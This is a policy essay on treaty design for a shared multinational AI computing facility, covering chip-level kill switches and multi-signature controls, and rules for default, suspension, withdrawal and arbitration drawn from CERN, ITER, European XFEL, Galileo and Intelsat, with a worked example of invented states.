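| Rule for nine founders | Fewest states that can stop the machines |
|---|---|
| Any one can switch off | 1 |
| Three must agree to switch off | 3 |
| All nine must sign each renewal | 1 |
| Five must sign each renewal | 5 |
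| Any one can sign a renewal | 9 |

Requiring every state to sign a renewal gives each one a veto. Aarne and Petrie examine this problem in a design for AI chips that accept new rules only if a group of governments has signed them. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid update would lock down. Any of these governments could therefore threaten to disable every chip by refusing to sign. If it had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, it could disable everyone else's and keep using its own.

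Aarne and Petrie propose requiring unanimity for new rules but letting a majority, or some other fraction, extend the old ones. This also has risks. If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could secretly keep using outdated rules after the others had agreed on stricter ones. If there are only three signatories and two must sign, any two can make demands of the third by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could fall back to a limited set of permitted uses instead of locking down. For a shared facility, those uses should include hospitals and other essential services.

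No founder should be able to shut down an entire facility that mainly runs public services. If the models were dangerous enough, some people would want every founder to have a veto, so that any state that noticed a serious threat could act at once. Letting a third of the founders suspend a single model for a week would provide most of that protection, while other models and members' own work continued.

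None of these rules stops the host from cutting the power, and they do little to stop it from keeping the machines running against the others' wishes. "Intelsat for AGI" includes kill switches for the second case, but if a switch sends an ordinary command over a network, the host can disconnect the cable or replace the equipment that receives the command. The switches would fail against such a host unless the chips themselves stopped working without permission from abroad.

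### What works now and what is still a proposal

Chips with that ability do not exist yet. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to control AI hardware and rated how close each is to being usable. The most relevant ones for a shared facility are:

| Readiness | Method | What members could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Usage records, power meters, inspections and blocking user accounts | Detect misuse, and stop it if the operator cooperates |
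| Near term | Checking a chip's location by timing its signals to known servers | Find out whether chips have left the site |
| Needs research and development | Meters and off-switches inside the chip | Limit a host that controls the building |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically | Prevent one state from starting a run alone |

Secret sharing is ordinary cryptography, and members could use it for stored models today. Nobody has built a prototype that applies shared approval to training runs. Designers would still have to decide who manages the keys and what happens when a government does not respond.

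Aarne and Petrie discuss a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which would put a second processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take about four more years before enough chips had them. Even the shorter total, about five and a half years, is longer than the life of a facility's first machine.

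These controls could also increase dependence on the supplier. A hidden flaw in the design might let the chipmaker's government disable chips after they are sold, a power that export licences do not give it. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival groups of countries design the security parts together, or that each group build its own processor, with the chip working only when both agree. A middle power without a chip industry would have to trust one of these groups or hire experts to check the design.

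A group that wants to start soon should therefore rely on methods that already work. Members can keep their own copies of ordinary models and reserve divided keys for the few they consider too dangerous for one state to hold alone.

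## Handling default, suspension and withdrawal

Members of a shared facility want computing time that nobody can cut off. They also want the power to cut off a member that stops paying, breaks the security rules or attacks another member. These aims conflict because a majority could use any such power against an innocent member it dislikes.

Three research facilities with Russian partners responded differently after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia. ITER, the fusion project in France, kept Russia as a full member. The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, suspended its work with Russian institutions but did not remove Russia from its founding treaty.

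### CERN let an agreement expire

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and its scientists worked there under a cooperation agreement. According to CERN (2023), such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice. The Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. In December 2023, the Council gave notice that the cooperation agreement would end on 30 November 2024, along with the separate agreements that let Russian institutes take part in experiments.

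The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reported that 17 of the 23 member states voted in the secret ballot to end the agreement, and that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The decision needed a two-thirds majority. CERN's 2022 resolutions on Russia calculated that majority from all member states, including any that abstained. On that basis the proposal needed 16 votes, and two more abstentions would have defeated it. The agreement would then have renewed automatically for another five years.

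Russia's departure cost CERN little. The other partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in funding to run the experiments and 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

The effect on users was greater. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked at CERN before the invasion, and roughly 500 lost access when the agreement ended, according to Chemistry World (2024). CERN's management had told the Council that 55 Russian and Belarusian scientists were critical to running its largest accelerator. About 90 scientists found posts at institutes elsewhere and could stay, because the decision applied to institutions, not nationality. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to their data for a year.

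CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research but allows no new joint projects with it. The institute is an international body near Moscow that gets nearly 80 per cent of its budget from Russia. A computing facility that suspended a state would likewise have to decide how to treat companies and international bodies that the state largely controls.

Science4Peace, a group of scientists who opposed the decision, asked whether countries would still invest in projects that might later exclude them. This is a serious objection for a computing facility, which needs its members' money in advance. But CERN kept its promise to Russia, honouring the agreement until it expired and giving almost a year's notice. A state that wants more security needs a longer agreement or full membership.

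### Why Russia is still in ITER

Russia has much stronger rights in ITER. The founding agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, contains no procedure for expelling a member, so the other members could not vote to remove Russia. They could end the whole agreement only if every member consented, including Russia.

Russia bears 9.1 per cent of the construction cost of the ITER fusion reactor. Members provide about nine-tenths of their contributions as finished parts, according to ITER, so losing a member could leave the project short of parts as well as money. Russia's parts include a large magnet coil and devices that heat the fusion fuel.

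ITER has even expanded its work with Russian institutions. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian state research centre, on joint research and training (ITER (2026)). Russia's science minister visited the site the following month.

European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), a Ukrainian critique, argues that organisations linked to the Kurchatov Institute also work for Russia's defence sector, which casts doubt on the peaceful nature of the cooperation. It cites CERN as proof that cutting ties is possible, but accepts that the two bodies have different legal foundations.

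An ITER member could still withhold some equipment or technology from Russia without expelling it, because the agreement does not oblige members to make transfers that breach their own export controls. A computing treaty with the same exception would let any member block another's access by changing its own national law.

ITER membership is almost irrevocable, so the other members must keep working with a state that most of them have sanctioned. That may be tolerable for a fusion experiment that publishes its results, but it would be much harder to accept in a facility whose computers could help an army plan attacks or break into networks.

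### Russia's stake in the European XFEL

The European XFEL belongs to a German limited company whose shareholders come from the states party to its founding treaty. Russia took part through the Kurchatov Institute. In March 2022, according to Science|Business, the company announced that it would make no new agreements with Russian institutions and would suspend existing ones, but it has continued to list Russia among the 12 treaty states.

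Russia paid 26 per cent of the construction cost, more than any country except Germany, which paid 57 per cent. German law requires three-quarters of the votes cast to change the articles of such a company. If Russia's share of the votes equals its share of the cost, it can block any change to the articles by itself.

The Russian institutions lost most of the practical benefit but Russia kept its stake, much as Iran kept its shares in Eurodif without receiving uranium. Suspension was quick because nobody had to buy Russia out. But it did not settle what Russia should pay towards running costs while its institutions could not work there, or what would happen to its stake if the suspension became permanent. A treaty should answer both questions in advance.

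| Facility | Russia's position | Vote on removal | Russia's contribution | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Observer with a five-year agreement | 17 of 23 states in favour | 2.3 million francs a year, plus equipment | About 500 scientists lost access |
| ITER | Full member that nobody can expel | None possible | 9.1 per cent of construction | Work continues |
| European XFEL | Treaty state with a shareholder | No public record of one | 26 per cent of construction | Agreements with Russian institutions suspended |

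In these three cases, the only partner removed was the one that was cheapest to replace. Its weaker legal position probably mattered more, but a state that provides a large share of a facility has some protection whatever the treaty's terms.

### Britain and Galileo

Britain lost access to the Public Regulated Service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, although it had not attacked anyone or missed a payment. Anyone can use Galileo's open signal, but only authorised users can receive this service, an encrypted signal for armed forces, emergency services and other government users that is harder to jam or fake.

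Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, and British companies had built important parts of it. But a 2011 EU decision, adopted while Britain was a member, tied the right to use the secure service to EU membership rather than payment. Member states have unlimited and uninterrupted access. A non-member needs two agreements with the EU, one on protecting secret information and one on the terms of access, and even then it cannot make the receivers' security modules.

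After Britain voted to leave, the EU was willing to discuss British use of the signal. Britain also wanted its companies to keep working on the secure parts of the system and its government to see how they worked, so that its forces would not depend on technology they could not check. The EU refused, and Britain gave up in late 2018. It received no refund. It considered building its own system but dropped that plan in 2020.

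The EU had a reasonable case for keeping security work among states bound by its laws and courts. But nobody had settled in advance what a departing state would get for its investment, so Britain had to negotiate when it had least to offer. A computing treaty should specify whether a former member can keep using the machines it funded, for how long and at what price. It should treat use of the machines separately from access to their security design, because use is much easier to grant to an outsider.

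### What should count as a default

The treaty should list the grounds for suspension. A vague ground, such as "conduct contrary to the aims of the facility", would let a majority suspend a member over an ordinary political quarrel. Four grounds would cover most of the serious cases:

| Conduct | First response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | Loss of votes and training time after three months | Nobody: it is automatic |
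| Breach of the rules on use or security | The operator stops the job at once; a wider suspension lasts up to 60 days | The Director-General, then two-thirds of the other members |
| Blocking or seizing a site | The host's time at other sites goes to the members it cut off | The Director-General, under the release rule |
| Armed attack on another state | Loss of votes and training time at once, and of all other time after 30 days | Two-thirds of the other members |

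Aggression, the last ground, is the hardest to define. If it covered only attacks on members, the group could not suspend a member for invading an outsider. If each government judged for itself what counted as aggression, the clause would be too easy to abuse. The treaty could require a finding by an outside body. CERN suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia in 1992 after a UN Security Council resolution, but Russia can veto any such resolution about itself. A two-thirds vote of the UN General Assembly would be a better trigger. In March 2022, 141 states in the Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, far more than two-thirds of those voting.

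The 30 days give hospitals and other public services time to move elsewhere. Exempting them indefinitely would be risky in a war, because the operator may not be able to tell whether a program serves a hospital or an army.

The facility should also ensure that members gain nothing by suspending a partner. If the other members could take a suspended state's computing time, they would have a reason to find fault with a partner whenever the machines were busy. The operator should instead sell that time to outside users and credit the proceeds to the suspended state, applying them first to its debts.

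Expulsion needs a higher threshold than suspension, and the accused state should not vote. ECMWF's convention excludes the accused state from the vote but requires all other members that vote to agree, so one ally can block expulsion. CERN's convention allows expulsion by two-thirds of all member states. For a group of five to ten, requiring all but one of the other members to agree seems a good compromise. In a ten-member body, eight of the other nine would have to agree, so the accused state would need two allies to stay. In a group of three, both of the others should have to agree.

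If members hold separate shares in each machine, most groups will seldom need to expel anyone. Members can leave a state they distrust out of the next purchase, and its rights will end when the old machine retires, normally within four years. CERN's five-year agreements worked in a similar way.

### Intelsat's rules on leaving

The two Intelsat agreements of 1971, which took effect in 1973, are the best model text because they cover every stage from a late payment to a final settlement. Their rules on missed payments applied to the investors:

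1. Interest ran from the due date.
2. After three months, the investor's rights were automatically suspended, but its obligations continued.
3. After three more months, the Board of Governors could recommend that the investor "be deemed to have withdrawn".
4. The investor could put its case to the Board and then to the Meeting of Signatories, which made the decision.
5. If the meeting rejected the recommendation, the investor got its rights back once it had paid.

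The automatic step is valuable because no government has to accuse another. ECMWF is far more lenient, since a member loses its vote only when its debts exceed its contributions for the current and previous years combined, and even then the other members can let it vote. Two years is half the life of an AI chip, so a computing facility could not wait that long.

Intelsat's suspension removed all of an investor's rights at once, which is too blunt for computing. A computing treaty should first take away a member's votes and training runs, and leave its public services running until membership ends.

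For other breaches, Intelsat gave an investor three months after a formal notice to correct the problem. The Assembly of Parties could also expel a state by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Expulsion took effect immediately, and the rules did not bar the accused state from voting. A computing treaty should delay the effect of expulsion and exclude the accused state from the vote.

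States could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. They lost their votes as soon as they gave notice, which kept them from influencing plans that would not bind them. ITER's members could not withdraw until the agreement had been in force for ten years, and a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year. Europe, as host, cannot withdraw. ECMWF's notice period is between two and three years, depending on the month a state gives notice.

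Twelve months' notice of withdrawal would suit a computing facility, since it gives the other members time to find a new partner before the next purchase. The host should have to give longer notice and keep its site open until the machines there are retired or the others have moved them.

ECMWF's convention also provides that the Centre closes if a member's departure would raise the others' contributions by a fifth or more, unless they decide by double majority to continue. A rise of that size occurs when the departing state pays at least one-sixth of the budget. On the founding scale of contributions, West Germany or France could have triggered the rule alone, while Britain, with 16.66 per cent, fell just short. A computing treaty should reverse the default, so that the facility continues unless the remaining members vote to close it. Otherwise a large member could use the threat of leaving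 as a veto.

### Arbitration with deadlines

A member that disputes its suspension needs a quick decision from someone other than its accusers. At ITER, the chair of the Council can try to mediate within 90 days of a request, but arbitration requires the consent of both sides. ECMWF's arbitration is compulsory, but the sides have three months to agree on another method, two months to name their arbitrators and two more to choose a chairman. Seven months could pass before one side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make any missing appointments.

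Intelsat was faster because it kept a standing panel of 11 legal experts. The state bringing the case named its arbitrator at once, and the other side had 60 days to name a second. Those two had 30 days to choose a president from the panel. If they did not, the panel's chairman had ten days to choose one. Appointing the tribunal could therefore take about 100 days. If one side refused to take part, the tribunal could rule against it after checking that the case was well founded.

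A computing treaty could shorten these periods to 15, ten and five days. It should also set a deadline for the ruling, perhaps 60 days after the tribunal forms. Intelsat had no such deadline. Its tribunals could "indicate" temporary measures while they considered a case. A computing treaty should make such measures binding, so that the tribunal can restore a member's access before the final decision.

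Intelsat also barred its investors from claiming compensation, from the organisation or from one another, for a service that was unavailable, late or faulty. Such a rule would ruin an access guarantee. A computing treaty should give a wrongly suspended member its lost hours back, plus extra hours, and money for any losses that those hours cannot repair. The states that voted for the suspension should pay for this compensation, which would make them more careful about the evidence.

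### Money, data and models after an exit

Intelsat paid a departing investor the book value of its share, minus its debts and its part of any contracts approved before it left. Intelsat could spread the payment over the period in which the other investors got their capital back, so a sudden exit did not use up its cash. Under ECMWF's harsher terms, a departing member loses its rights to the Centre's assets and must still help pay for existing commitments.

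Intelsat's rule is fairer for a computing facility, but an independent valuer should set the price if the departing state requests it. In a chip shortage, old machines may be worth more than their book value, and the other members could profit by pushing a partner out.

A computing treaty should let a former member keep any model whose training it helped pay for, just as ITER's members keep their licences to the project's inventions after they leave. The operator should return the former member's data within 30 days, in a format that other machines can read, and then delete the remaining copies under an independent auditor's supervision. Even an expelled state should get its data back, since a facility that could withhold tax or health records as leverage would deter members.

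If the group protects a model's weights with a divided key, a departing state still holds its part of that key, so the other states should also re-encrypt the weights under a new key, divide that key among themselves and destroy the old encrypted copies. They should do this before the departure takes effect, while enough of them can still open the files.

### Who can enforce an award

A tribunal can order a state to pay or to restore access, but it cannot enforce the order itself. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, but these courts generally cannot seize embassies, military equipment or other property that a state uses for public purposes. Finding commercial assets can take years. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, who were still pursuing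 Russian assets more than a decade later.

Other courts are useful only in some cases. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a member state that ignores its judgments, which would help a facility founded under EU law. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute if the treaty gives it that power. The UN Security Council can enforce that court's judgments, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto enforcement.

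The facility should therefore hold security from each member. When it joins, a member could deposit six months of payments in a bank outside its own territory and the host's. The tribunal could order the bank to pay the injured party directly. The facility could also deduct an award against a member from its computing time or its share in the machines. If a host seizes a site, the best security is the host's computing time in other countries. If the host has neither a deposit nor machines abroad, the other members can do little except stop paying and take their case to court.

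### From a missed payment to exit

The invented states of Arden, Belmar and Corrin can show how these clauses fit together. Their $1 billion machine has 10,000 accelerators and a four-year life, and Corrin owns a quarter of it. The three states permanently divide 2,000 accelerators for public services and take turns using the other 8,000 for training. Running costs are $120 million a year, so Corrin owes $30 million each January. At the start of the third year, it does not pay:

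| Date | What happens | What Corrin can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Corrin misses the payment, and interest starts | Everything |
| 1 February | The Director-General sends a formal warning and offers a payment plan | Everything |
| 1 April | Corrin automatically loses its votes and training time, which the operator starts to sell | 500 accelerators for public services |
| 1 July | Arden and Belmar vote to end Corrin's membership, and Corrin goes to arbitration | The same 500 |
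| 1 August | The tribunal is complete | The same 500 |
| 1 October | The tribunal upholds the decision, and membership ends | The same 500, now as a paying customer |
| 1 April, year 4 | Corrin's public services finish moving elsewhere | Nothing |

If Corrin believed the bill was wrong, it could pay the money into a neutral account in February and keep all its rights while the arbitrators decided.

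Corrin's share of the training time equals 2,000 accelerators, whose hardware costs $50 million a year. If outside users pay 60 per cent of that, the operator earns $2.5 million a month for Corrin's account. By October it has collected $15 million towards the $22.5 million Corrin owes for nine months of running costs, leaving $7.5 million unpaid.

The machine is then worth $312.5 million, and Corrin's quarter is worth about $78 million. Arden and Belmar subtract the debt and owe Corrin about $71 million, before interest. They can pay it over the machine's remaining 15 months. They can also deduct the cost to Corrin of the six months of computing time for public services, about $9 million, which leaves about $61 million.

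Corrin therefore leaves with most of the value of its share, and its hospitals have a year from the first loss of rights to find other computers. Arden and Belmar lose a partner but recover the debt without going to a foreign court. If Corrin were the host, however, it could keep the machines running for itself, and Arden and Belmar could offset their loss only with Corrin's deposit and its computing time abroad.
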